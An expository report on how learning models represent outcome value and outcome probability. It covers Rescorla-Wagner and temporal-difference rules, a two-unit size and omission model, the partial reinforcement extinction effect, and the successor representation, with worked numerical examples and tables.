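# Separating Outcome Value from Outcome Probability in Learned Reward Signals

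## Reward, probability and prediction error: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals learn that a tone predicts food. In most of these systems, the agent learns one number for each situation, an estimate of how much reward will follow. That number combines how good the outcome is with how likely it is to happen, and the agent usually cannot separate the two afterwards.

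The literature uses "value" loosely. In this report, a *reward* is the number an agent receives at one moment. *Outcome value* is how good an outcome is if it occurs, regardless of how likely it is. When the outcome is an amount of one good, such as juice, its value is the reward size. *Outcome probability* is the chance that the outcome occurs in a given situation. *Expected value* is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons* traces this idea to Blaise Pascal's work on gambles in the seventeenth century. For example, a ticket that pays 10 one time in five, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 2.

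A *value function* extends this to rewards spread over time. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the usual definition. Writing r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps from state s onward:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. No agent starts out knowing this average, so in practice a value function is a learned estimate of it.

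A *reward model* is a network that supplies rewards instead of forecasting them. It scores the outputs of another model, most often a chatbot's answers. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the typical design, in which a language model reads the prompt and the answer, and one extra layer turns its internal representation of the text into a single score. The training data are usually comparisons. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, people pick the better of two answers, so they don't have to grade each on an absolute scale. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), a higher score means that the raters are more likely to prefer that answer. The score therefore also reflects a probability, but it is the probability of a rater's choice rather than of an outcome in the world.

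### Learning from prediction errors

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal learns that a cue predicts food. For a single cue it reads:

V ← V + α(R − V)

V is the prediction before the trial, R is the reward that arrives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the *reward prediction error*. The larger this error, the more the prediction changes, and a reward that matches the prediction leaves it unchanged.

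With α = 0.2, a starting prediction of 0, and a reward of size 1 on each of the first three trials, the first error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. The second error is 0.8 and V becomes 0.36; the third is 0.64 and V becomes 0.488. On the fourth trial the experimenter withholds the food. This is an *omission*, the absence of a reward when the learner expected one. R is 0, the error is −0.488, and V drops to about 0.39. A very small portion of food would also have lowered V, by slightly less. The rule cannot represent that the food has kept its value but was not delivered.

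Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a whole trial as one moment. Sutton (1988) introduced temporal-difference methods, which carry the same idea through time. Their error compares two successive predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it adds r to its estimate of future reward from s′ and subtracts its previous estimate, V(s). It then multiplies the difference by the learning rate α and adds the result to V(s).

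Suppose a light comes on and, after a short pause, food of size 1 arrives. The five trials below use α = 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1), and every estimate starts at 0. The food is missing on the fourth trial.

| Trial | Reward | Error, light to pause | Error, end of pause | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
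| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.88 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The prediction moves backwards from the food to the light over successive trials. On trial 4 the food is omitted, but the light's value still rises because it is updated when the pause begins, before the food is due. The large negative error comes when the food fails to arrive, a pattern that neuroscientists also found in dopamine neurons. On trial 5 the food returns, but the light's value falls because it is now updated from the pause's value, which the omission lowered on trial 4.

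Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives an everyday example. A driver leaving the highway expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a slow truck and expects to need 10 more, so there is already a temporal-difference error of 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes before the drive ends. The drive from the exit eventually takes 23 minutes. A learner that waits for this final figure and uses a learning rate of one half would add 4 minutes to its estimate for that exit. Sutton and Barto note that this is probably too much, since the truck was likely just bad luck. The learning rule can't take this into account, because it corrects by the same fraction of the error whatever the cause.

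### Two options, one number

*Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the limits of a single learned value by comparing a gamble, which gives a reward of size 1 with probability 0.5, with a sure reward of size 0.5.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule settles where its upward and downward steps cancel on average. For a reward of size m that arrives with probability p, that means

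p(m − V) + (1 − p)(0 − V) = 0

and so V = pm. The gamble gives 0.5 × 1 and the sure reward gives 1 × 0.5. Both end at 0.5. (With a fixed learning rate the gamble's estimate never quite rests: at α = 0.2 it goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after a win and to 0.4 after a loss, while the sure reward's estimate stays put. The errors on the way to the estimate differ, then, but the learner does not keep the errors.)

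The two options are worth the same to an agent that wants the highest average reward in a world that never changes. Knowing only the average is no longer enough when something changes, or when the agent cares about more than the average.

Suppose a reward of size 1 arrives. On the gamble this is an ordinary win, and the estimate should stay near 0.5. On the sure reward the payment has doubled, and if the change is permanent, the estimate should rise to 1. The single-number learner has the same stored value in both cases, so it computes the same error of +0.5 and moves to 0.6 in both. If it were told that all payments were doubling, it could double its estimate and be right about either option. But it cannot detect a doubling on its own, because it has no record of the old size. Announcing the new amount ("from now on, 2 units") would not help either, since the expected value would then be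 1 for the gamble and 2 for the sure reward.

An unrewarded trial raises the same problem, because the learner again makes the same update for both options, from 0.5 to 0.4. The gamble goes unrewarded on half of all trials, so one more omission gives no reason to think anything has changed. But after the sure option has delivered its reward a hundred times in a row, a single omission is strong evidence of a change. One measure of the difference between the options is entropy, the average surprise of an outcome. With two possible outcomes, entropy peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 0.5, as *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* notes, and falls to zero when the outcome is certain.

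The expected reward also leaves out risk, which is usually measured as the variance of the reward. For a single possible reward, the variance is m²p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the gamble and 0 for the sure reward. People do respond to risk. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which participants learned about stimuli with equal average rewards but different variances. A temporal-difference model with different learning rates for positive and negative errors fitted their choices best, and people who learned faster from negative errors were more averse to risk.

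That result partly supports using a single number. If negative errors count twice as much as positive ones, the learned value of the gamble settles at 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the agent picks the sure reward. But a sure reward of size 1/3 would also have a learned value of 1/3. The estimate now combines reward size, probability and attitude to risk, which are harder to separate than size and probability alone.

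Lowe and colleagues add a practical reason for keeping value and probability separate. A large but rare reward may be worth investigating, because an animal that learns why it is rare might be able to make it come more often. A small, reliable reward with the same expected value offers no such opportunity.

### When every reward is 0 or 1

Many tasks end in plain success or failure, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected value is then

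1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end of an undiscounted task, the value of a state is the probability of succeeding from it. Brun and Sun rely on this identity. For example, a counter might start on the middle square of a row of five, move left or right at the toss of a coin, and earn 1 only if it leaves by the right-hand end. The values of the squares, from left to right, are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, which are also the chances of leaving on the right from each square.

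When every reward is the same size, expected value is proportional to probability, so measuring one also measures the other, and nobody can tell which an agent has learned. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* reports that two monkeys learned pictures that signalled a drop of juice with probability 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and that they licked more in anticipation as the probability rose. The paper interprets this as a sign that the animals told the pictures apart by expected value. But the drop was always about 0.15 ml, so the licking fits probability equally well, and only an experiment that also varies the drop size can separate the two.

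Rewards of this kind are now common in training language models. A checking program marks an answer to a mathematics problem as correct or incorrect, and according to *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), the training objective reduces to maximizing the model's success probability on a single attempt. Some robotics work uses the probability itself as the reward. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the reward at each moment is the expected chance that the attempt will succeed, given everything up to then. By the definitions above, this reward is both an outcome probability and a value function.

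The identity also applies to tasks that are not all-or-nothing. Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that a final return between 0 and 1 can be replaced by a random reward that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. For example, a return of 0.5 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0. This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so a method that maximizes the probability of success under the random reward also maximizes the original objective. The proof deliberately replaces a sure reward with a gamble, which is valid because the objective depends only on the average return, and that is the same for both.

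With discounting, the value of a state no longer equals the probability of success, because it also depends on delay. If success has a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a certain success seven steps away has a value of about 0.48, close to the 0.5 of an even chance of success right now. The value alone is therefore not enough to separate probability from delay.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Saying that a learning system represents reward size and probability "separately" can mean that it stores them in different places, that both can be recovered from one store, or that it updates them independently. A system can have some of these properties without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

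Recovery does not need different places. Take a learner that keeps the mean μ and the variance σ² of the rewards it has seen for an option. Neither number is a size or a probability. But if the option pays either one fixed amount or nothing, simple algebra gives both:

m = μ + σ²/μ and p = μ²/(μ² + σ²)

For the gamble, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, these give a size of 1 and a probability of 0.5. For the sure reward, with the same mean and no variance, they give a size of 0.5 and a probability of 1. A reader who knows the formula can therefore recover both size and probability from the mean and variance, but this doesn't show whether the agent itself uses that information. The same question arises whenever a researcher decodes a quantity from a brain or a network.

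Storing reward size and probability separately does little to guarantee that either estimate is correct. Suppose a learner keeps a size estimate m and a probability estimate p, predicts a reward of mp, and receives a reward R. It changes each estimate by the learning rate times the error, R − mp, times the other estimate. If it starts at the correct values, m = 1 and p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.2, one omitted reward lowers p to 0.4. It also lowers m to 0.95, although the omission gives no information about size. Because the error depends on the estimates only through their product, its average is zero at m = 0.5 and p = 1, just as it is at the correct values.

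Independent updating means that evidence about one quantity does not change the estimate of the other. A simple way to do this is to correct m only on trials when a reward arrives, using the error R − m, and to correct p on every trial according to whether one arrived. After an omission on the gamble, m stays at 1 and p falls to 0.4. Their product is 0.4, the same estimate the single-number learner would have reached, so with equal learning rates the forecast is no better yet. Separate updating helps when the two learning rates differ. If the learner sets m to the size of the most recent reward but changes p slowly, a reward of size 1 raises its estimate to 1 on the sure option but only to 0.6 on the gamble. However, the learner has to decide on every trial whether a reward arrived, which Rescorla and Wagner's rule does not require.

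## Learning reward size and reward omission separately

A learner can separate size from probability without storing a probability. In *Emotional learning*, Morén and Balkenius (2000) proposed a model with two learning units. A *size unit* learns how large the reward is and never unlearns it. An *omission unit* learns how much of that reward tends to go missing. The expected reward is the size minus the missing amount.

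The two researchers named the units after parts of the brain. The size unit stands for the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for emotional learning. The omission unit stands for the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Morén (2002), in *Emotion and Learning*, sets out the equations and warns that the names are only labels for parts of a model. He had two reasons for making the size unit one-way. First, some experiments suggest that learning in the amygdala is permanent or very hard to reverse, though recordings from single neurons test this more directly. Second, an animal that has learned to fear something takes a large risk if it goes back to check.

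### A simplified version

The rules below simplify Morén's equations to a single cue and one update per trial. M is the size estimate, N is the omission estimate, and R is the reward received.

M ← M + α · max(0, R − M)

N ← N + β · (max(0, M − R) − N)

expected reward = M − N

The first rule discards negative errors, so M can rise but never fall. In the second rule, M − R is the shortfall, the amount by which the reward fell short of the stored size. On an unrewarded trial the shortfall is the whole of M, and N moves up towards M. After a full-sized reward the shortfall is zero, and N moves back towards zero. Morén used learning rates of α = 0.2 and β = 0.4. (He also has a separate rule for unrewarded trials, but with a single cue it gives the same result as the one here.)

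Take the gamble from the previous section, a reward of size 1 with probability 0.5. The rewarded trials bring M up to 1, where it stays. N then moves towards 1 on half the trials and towards 0 on the other half. In general, for a reward that arrives with probability p, the steps cancel on average when

p(0 − N) + (1 − p)(M − N) = 0

which gives N = (1 − p)M. For the gamble, N is 0.5 and the expected reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same figure that Rescorla and Wagner's rule reaches. But N divided by M is 1 − p, the probability of no reward. For the sure reward of size 0.5, M is 0.5 and N is 0, so the ratio is 0. The two options have the same expected reward and different stored states.

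Lowe and colleagues point out that this ratio amounts to a probability, which the model's inventors had not said explicitly. The ratio works this way only because M does not fall when rewards are omitted. If M fell, the learner would have no fixed amount to compare the omitted reward with.

The ratio is also noisy. With β at 0.4, if rewards and omissions strictly alternate, N swings between 0.375 and 0.625. A good estimate of the probability requires averaging N over many trials or using a smaller β.

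With several cues, the omission unit can learn that a particular cue predicts no reward. Morén simulated this by rewarding one cue when it appeared alone but not when it appeared with a second cue. He then paired the second cue with a third, which had always brought reward. The response to the pair was small and faded at once, although the third cue alone still produced a strong response. Animals show the same effect, which psychologists call conditioned inhibition.

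### Extinction and savings

Suppose a cue has always brought a reward of size 1, and training has gone on long enough for M to reach 1 and N to be 0. The experimenter then stops the food, which begins *extinction*, the phase in which a previously rewarded response no longer earns anything. N rises by 40% of the remaining gap on each trial, so after five trials the expected reward is below 0.1, while M is still 1.

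When the food returns, N has to shrink, but the model doesn't have to learn the reward's size again. The expected reward takes 11 rewarded trials to rise above 0.9 the first time and five the second time. Psychologists call this faster relearning *savings*, and it is well established in animals. Rescorla and Wagner's rule doesn't produce savings, because extinction returns its single estimate to zero and relearning takes as long as the original learning.

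However, storing the two estimates separately is not enough to produce savings. If α and β were both 0.2, relearning after complete extinction would take 11 trials, as many as the first time. Lowe and colleagues attribute savings to the different learning rates, which are possible only because the model has two estimates.

Without the omission unit, the model can learn to predict rewards but cannot unlearn those predictions. Morén compares this with observations of patients with frontal lobe damage.

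### When the reward shrinks

Because the size unit M can only increase, the model misrepresents a reward that shrinks. Suppose the cue has always brought a reward of size 1 and now always brings one of size 0.5. M stays at 1, and N settles at 0.5 because the reward falls short by 0.5 on every trial. These are the same values as for the gamble, so the model cannot distinguish a reward that has halved in size from one that is missing half the time.

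The table shows where the estimates settle on average in four cases.

| What the cue brings | M | N | Expected reward | Probability of no reward according to N/M | True probability of no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 on half the trials | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Size 0.5 on every trial | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Size 1 at first, then 0.5 on every trial | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
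| Size 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The expected reward is right in every row, but the ratio N/M is wrong in the last two because M tracks the largest reward the cue has brought and N tracks the average shortfall from that maximum. N/M equals the probability of no reward only if the reward is always the same size when it comes. A single unusually large reward would also distort the ratio permanently.

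Animals react to the drop in a reward as well as to its new size. Morén describes a 1942 experiment by Crespi in which rats ran down a runway for 1, 16 or 256 food pellets. Crespi then gave all of them 16. The rats used to 256 slowed until they ran more slowly than the rats that had received 16 all along. In the two-unit model, if the estimates had no upper limit, M would stay at 256 and N would rise to 240. The expected reward would be 16, which is correct but doesn't explain the extra slowing. The ratio would imply that 256 pellets arrive one time in 16. The model does keep a record of the old amount, though, as the rats evidently did.

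The omission unit N can reasonably treat a half portion as half an omission if it measures disappointment, but not if it measures probability. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) defines frustration as the negative emotion that follows when a reward is unexpectedly missing, small, late or out of reach, and groups all four under "unexpected reward downshift".

One fix is to let M fall slowly. Lowe and colleagues did this in another version of their model, for tasks in which the size of the reward changes. In the simplified rules, suppose M falls a tenth as fast as it rises. After the reward halves, M takes about 114 trials to cover 90% of the distance to 0.5. For the gamble, M also settles too low, at about 0.91 instead of 1, because it now drops a little on every unrewarded trial. Correcting M only when some reward arrives, as in the scheme at the end of the previous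 section, would avoid this bias.

### Adding time and choice

The model of Morén and Balkenius has no sense of time within a trial, so it cannot learn when a reward is due. Lowe and colleagues replaced its two errors with temporal-difference errors. With time in steps of 1, these are:

δ_size = r(t − 1) + τ[(1 − 1/τ)V_size(t) − V_size(t − 1)]

δ_omission = −δ_size + τ[(1 − 1/τ)V_omission(t) − V_omission(t − 1)]

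Here r is the reward signal and τ is a time constant. The first equation is the temporal-difference error from the previous section, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/τ and the change in value multiplied by τ. Only positive errors update the size estimate. The second equation replaces the reward with −δ_size. When an expected reward does not arrive, δ_size is negative, so −δ_size is positive and the omission estimate rises. If a trial is a single moment and the scaling is left out, the errors become R − M and (M − R) − N, which match the simplified version as long as the reward is no larger than M.

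The model represents time with a separate input for each step after the cue, so it can learn that food is due at a certain step and detect its omission then. Lowe and colleagues concede that this scheme is biologically unrealistic, because it requires the brain to carry an undiminished signal from the cue until the reward.

Their other addition connects expectations to actions. The model turns its two estimates into a *reward expectation* and an *omission expectation*. These suppress each other, so one usually dominates for a given cue. Both have learned links to the available responses. If a rat has often pressed the left lever while expecting no food, and food has sometimes followed, expecting no food starts to prompt it to press the left lever. The model also links cues directly to responses, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

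For a cue that brings reward half the time, the two expectations would both be near 0.5, and neither would control the choice. Suppression and S-shaped functions push the two estimates apart before the model acts on them, but Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that the results are no longer accurate probabilities.

### The partial reinforcement extinction effect

Lowe and colleagues tested their model on the *partial reinforcement extinction effect* (PREE), a well-known puzzle in animal learning. In many species, animals rewarded only some of the time often keep responding for longer in extinction than animals rewarded every time. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children rewarded for every correct response fell from 75% correct in training to 51% in extinction, while those rewarded only some of the time fell from 66% to 59%.

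A learner with one number per cue predicts the opposite, because its estimate for the partially rewarded cue starts lower and should reach any given low level sooner. Splitting the estimate in two does not change this prediction. In the simplified version, the expected reward falls below 0.1 after four unrewarded trials for the gamble and after five for a sure reward of size 1.

The main explanations differ in what they suppose an animal learns from unrewarded trials:

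- **Frustration.** In Abram Amsel's theory, as *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* summarizes it, a missing reward causes frustration, and the learner comes to anticipate more of it. With partial reward, it learns to keep responding while it expects to be frustrated. An animal that always received a reward has never had to do this. Lowe and colleagues cite an objection from Rescorla: the theory doesn't account for a PREE within one animal that has learned one cue with constant reward and another with partial reward.
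- **Memory of the last trial.** E. J. Capaldi's theory concerns the order of trials. In partial training, a reward often follows an unrewarded trial, so the memory of having just missed out becomes a signal to respond. Extinction supplies that signal on every trial. *Avian Emotions* describes a similar mechanism for birds when trials come in quick succession, and notes that it doesn't require any emotion.
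- **Counting omitted rewards.** Gallistel and Gibbon, and separately Nevin, proposed that animals stop after a certain number of expected rewards have failed to arrive. If that number is ten, an animal that expects a reward on every trial stops after ten trials, and one that expects a reward on half of them stops after 20.

(A Bayesian would say that partial reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training, as *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* points out.)

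Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, found that the proportion of rewarded trials in training predicts how many trials extinction takes, as expected if animals count trials. But partial reward usually also means fewer rewards per minute, and animals might be tracking that rate instead. Experimenters can separate proportion from rate by comparing a 12-second cue that brings food half the time with a 24-second cue that always does, since both give one reward per 24 seconds of cue. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, concluded that the unrewarded trials matter and the rate does not. In mice, however, two experiments in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* controlled the rate and found no partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).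 *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a thesis from the University of Sydney, concludes that animals learn both the outcome of each trial and the expected time to a reward. It reports a PREE even when rewards continued at a much lower rate, which theories based only on trials or only on time have difficulty explaining.

*Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (Jiao and Harris, 2024) provides some indirect support for Capaldi's theory, at least on the point that the order of trials matters.

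*Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) bears directly on whether animals store omissions separately. It reports that the PREE is weaker if there is a delay between training and extinction. This is probably because memories of unrewarded trials fade. Extinguished responding also tends to return after a delay, which suggests that the memory of the reward outlasts the memory of its absence. A model with separate size and omission estimates could reproduce this by letting only N decay with time, although the rules above don't include such decay.

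The effect also has limits. Hochman and Erev, in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), found that partial reward made people more likely to keep choosing the rewarded option in extinction, but that this increase was much smaller than the decrease during training. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports no such effect in mice that had learned to fear a cue.

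### Rats with two levers, students with one rule

Lowe and colleagues wanted to explain why two experiments had opposite results. In both, each subject learned one cue that was rewarded frequently and another that was rewarded less frequently.

Kruse and Overmier (1982) trained rats to press the left lever after one sound and the right lever after another, using a tone and a clicker. The levers appeared three seconds after the sound, and ten presses on the correct one completed the response. This always earned a food pellet for one sound, but only with probability 0.5 for the other. By the end of training, the rats chose correctly about 90% of the time for both sounds. In extinction, they showed a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE): after the partially rewarded sound, they kept choosing the lever they had learned for that sound for longer.

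Svartdal (2008) tested 56 students. A red or green light came on, a two-button sequence followed, and after 0.7 seconds the student had to enter a sequence. The correct answer was always the opposite of the one shown, whichever light was on. The reward was a message confirming that the answer was correct. It followed correct answers with probability 0.8 for one light and 0.4 for the other. In extinction, the students did better with the more frequently rewarded light, which is a reversed PREE.

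Lowe and colleagues argue that the number of correct responses explains the difference. Suppose the left lever is correct after the fully rewarded sound and the right lever is correct after the partially rewarded sound. During training, the fully rewarded sound evokes a reward expectation, which becomes linked to the left lever. The partially rewarded sound evokes an omission expectation, which becomes linked to the right lever. In extinction no food comes, and soon both sounds evoke an omission expectation, which prompts the model to press the right lever. In training, that lever was correct after the partially rewarded sound but wrong after the fully rewarded one. The steep drop in accuracy after the fully rewarded sound therefore happens partly because the model switches levers, which Lowe and colleagues call "a sort of counterfeit extinction".

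In Svartdal's experiment, both expectations lead to the same rule, so the switch does no harm. The light with more frequent reward has the advantage because its direct link from cue to response is stronger. Over the second and third blocks of simulated extinction, the model was correct 64% of the time for this light and 58% for the other.

Lowe and colleagues then tested the model with parts removed. Without the links from expectations to responses, it is an ordinary actor–critic, a standard reinforcement learning system in which one part learns values and another learns actions. This version produced a reversed PREE in both experiments, so it could explain the students' results but not the rats'. Without the direct link from cue to response, leaving only the links through expectations, the model failed in both experiments. The direct link has to guide early learning until the expectations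 are reliable enough to use.

### What the researchers fitted and what they predicted

Both sets of results were already published, so matching them was not a prediction. The match is also qualitative, because the simulations used different numbers of trials from the experiments and the same delay for rats and students.

The PREE appeared only when the model's learning rate for omission expectations was higher than its rate for the links from expectations to responses. The prediction of omission then soon became complete, and no error remained to weaken the link between omission and the lever. When the second rate was higher, the simulated rats showed a reversed PREE. Lowe and colleagues chose a range of rates that produced both a PREE and savings. Without further tuning, the same range always produced a reversed PREE in the simulation of Svartdal's students. This is only weak evidence for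 the model, because the ordinary actor–critic also reproduces the students' reversed PREE.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. When Lowe and colleagues plotted accuracy in extinction as a proportion of accuracy at the end of training, on a logarithmic scale, the rats still showed a PREE, but Svartdal's students no longer showed a reversed one. The students had done better with the more frequently rewarded light partly because they had learned it better during training.

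Neither experiment varied the size of the reward, so neither tested whether learners store size separately. The rats' results support the narrower claim that expecting no reward can act as a cue for a particular response. A learner that tracked only the probability of reward could also have such a cue.

The model makes predictions for new experiments. If Svartdal's task had a different correct rule for each light, people could show an ordinary PREE, though perhaps a weak one, because 0.8 and 0.4 are closer than 1.0 and 0.5. If the delay between cue and response were short enough, the PREE should disappear, because the omission expectation would not have time to build up and the direct link from cue to response would control the response instead.

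## Predicting outcomes first and valuing them second

The two-unit model of Morén and Balkenius does not distinguish a reward that has halved in size from one that arrives half the time, because both of its estimates are amounts of reward. A learner can avoid this by predicting outcomes instead. It learns how likely each outcome is in a situation, keeps a separate list of how good each outcome is, and multiplies the two when it needs a value. *Revaluation*, a change in how good an outcome is while its probability stays the same, then affects only the list.

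### The successor representation

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a system of this kind, the *successor representation*. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, Dayan showed that multiplying these expected visits by the rewards gives the ordinary value function.

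Let P be a table of one-step transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let w list the reward that each state brings. *Reward Bases* derives the result by regrouping the terms of the value function:

V = w + γPw + γ²P²w + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …)w = Mw

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and M is the sum in brackets. Multiplying M by I − γP cancels every term of that sum except I, so

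M = (I − γP)⁻¹

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and the pause ends with food of size 1 or with nothing, each half the time. Without discounting (γ = 1), M is:

| Starting from | Visits to light | Visits to pause | Visits to food | Visits to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pause | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The list w has a 1 for food and 0 for everything else, so the light's value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The 0.5 in the table is the outcome probability, and the 1 in the list is the outcome value.

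With discounting, M still excludes outcome value, but it mixes probability with delay, as a discounted value function does. If γ = 0.9, the light's entry for food falls to 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405.

Now the experimenter announces that the food has doubled in size. This learner changes one entry of w from 1 to 2, and the light's value immediately becomes 1. A single-number learner could not use the announcement.

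The agent can learn both M and w from experience. When it moves from one state to the next, it shifts the old state's row of M towards the new state's row, using the temporal-difference rule with visits in place of rewards. It corrects w only for the state it is in. Omitting the food therefore lowers only the entry for food in M, while a smaller portion lowers only the entry for food in w. This requires the agent to already recognize "food" and "nothing" as different states.

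### When the transitions change

Suppose instead that the pause now always ends in food, and that the learner finds this out from several trials that start at the pause rather than the light. The pause's row changes to 0, 1, 1, 0, and its value rises to 1. The light should now be worth 1 as well, but its row still has 0.5 under food. To correct that entry, the learner has to pass from the light to the pause again. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first such trial raises the entry to 0.75 and the second to 0.875.

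A *model-based* learner does better here. It stores the one-step probabilities P and works out the consequences when it has to decide. A *model-free* learner stores only the values it has already computed, as in Rescorla and Wagner's rule or Sutton's. The table compares the values the two learners assign to the light after they have learned about a change from the pause onward, but before they have seen the light again.

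| What changed | Correct value | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Food doubles in size | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause always leads to food | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) points out that inverting M gives I − γP, so in principle the one-step probabilities in P can be recovered from M. But this works only if the rows of M are consistent with one another. In the example, inverting the half-updated table gives an impossible probability of −0.5 for going straight from the light to food.

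M also depends on the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. If the agent has always turned left, the entry for the room on the right is close to zero, and even a large new reward in that room barely changes any value. So after a revaluation, Mw is the value of following the old policy, which may be far below the value of the best new one.

### Successor features

A realistic task has too many states to count visits to each. In 2017 Barreto and colleagues extended the idea to *successor features*, which predict the properties of future states. If φ lists the features the agent meets at each step and the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · w, then Lehnert and Littman give the prediction for taking action a in state s as

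ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

and the value of the action is ψ · w. An agent that has learned ψ can evaluate the same behaviour under new goals by changing the weights.

Suppose a button delivers a snack half the time, and the snack has a sweetness of 2 and a saltiness of 1. Pressing the button then has an expected sweetness of 1 and an expected saltiness of 0.5. Someone who likes sweetness (weight 1) and is indifferent to salt (weight 0) values the press at 1. If salt becomes unpleasant, with a weight of −1, the value drops to 0.5 without any new learning about the button.

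A button that always delivered a snack half as sweet and half as salty would have the same successor features as one that delivered the full snack half the time. Successor features separate what an outcome contains from how much the agent cares about it, but they combine amount with probability. Separating those two requires a feature for the event itself, such as "a snack arrived".

Successor features have the same weakness when transitions change. Lehnert and Littman address it by learning a compressed description of the states that stays useful when both transitions and rewards change. The agent still has to learn the new transitions between compressed states.

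### Do people store expected visits?

An unusual prediction of the successor representation is that people should adapt to a distant change in reward more easily than to a distant change in the route. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*.

In one experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. They watched chains of three images that ended in different rewards, then rated which of two starting images led to more reward. Next they saw the chains again from the middle image onward. In some games the experimenters had swapped the rewards at the end, and in others they had swapped the links between the middle and final images. Both changes had the same effect on the correct values of the starting images. Finally, people rated the starting images again without having revisited them.

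People's preferences shifted more after a change in rewards than after a change in links, by about 2.9 standard errors, but people adapted well to both. The shift after a change in rewards was about 10 standard errors larger than in control games where nothing changed, and the shift after a change in links was about 9 standard errors larger. A pure successor representation predicts no shift after a change in links, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine it with model-based planning. People also responded more slowly after a change in links, as they would if they had to work out the new route.

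A simpler possible explanation is that people learn new rewards faster than new links. The other experiment, in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, tested this. It changed only the rewards, making a previously neglected room worth visiting. A learner with near-zero expected visits to that room should still fail to adapt. People adapted less well to this change than to an ordinary change in reward, which favours the successor representation.

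Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, found a sharper contrast on the main prediction and the opposite result for neglected rooms. In an online task with ten states, 130 people with low-risk drinking habits looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment. The estimated odds that they switched to a new path were more than 1,000 times as high after a change in rewards as after a change in transitions. After a transition change, they switched no more often than in the control condition. They adapted to a reward in a neglected room about as well as to any other new reward.

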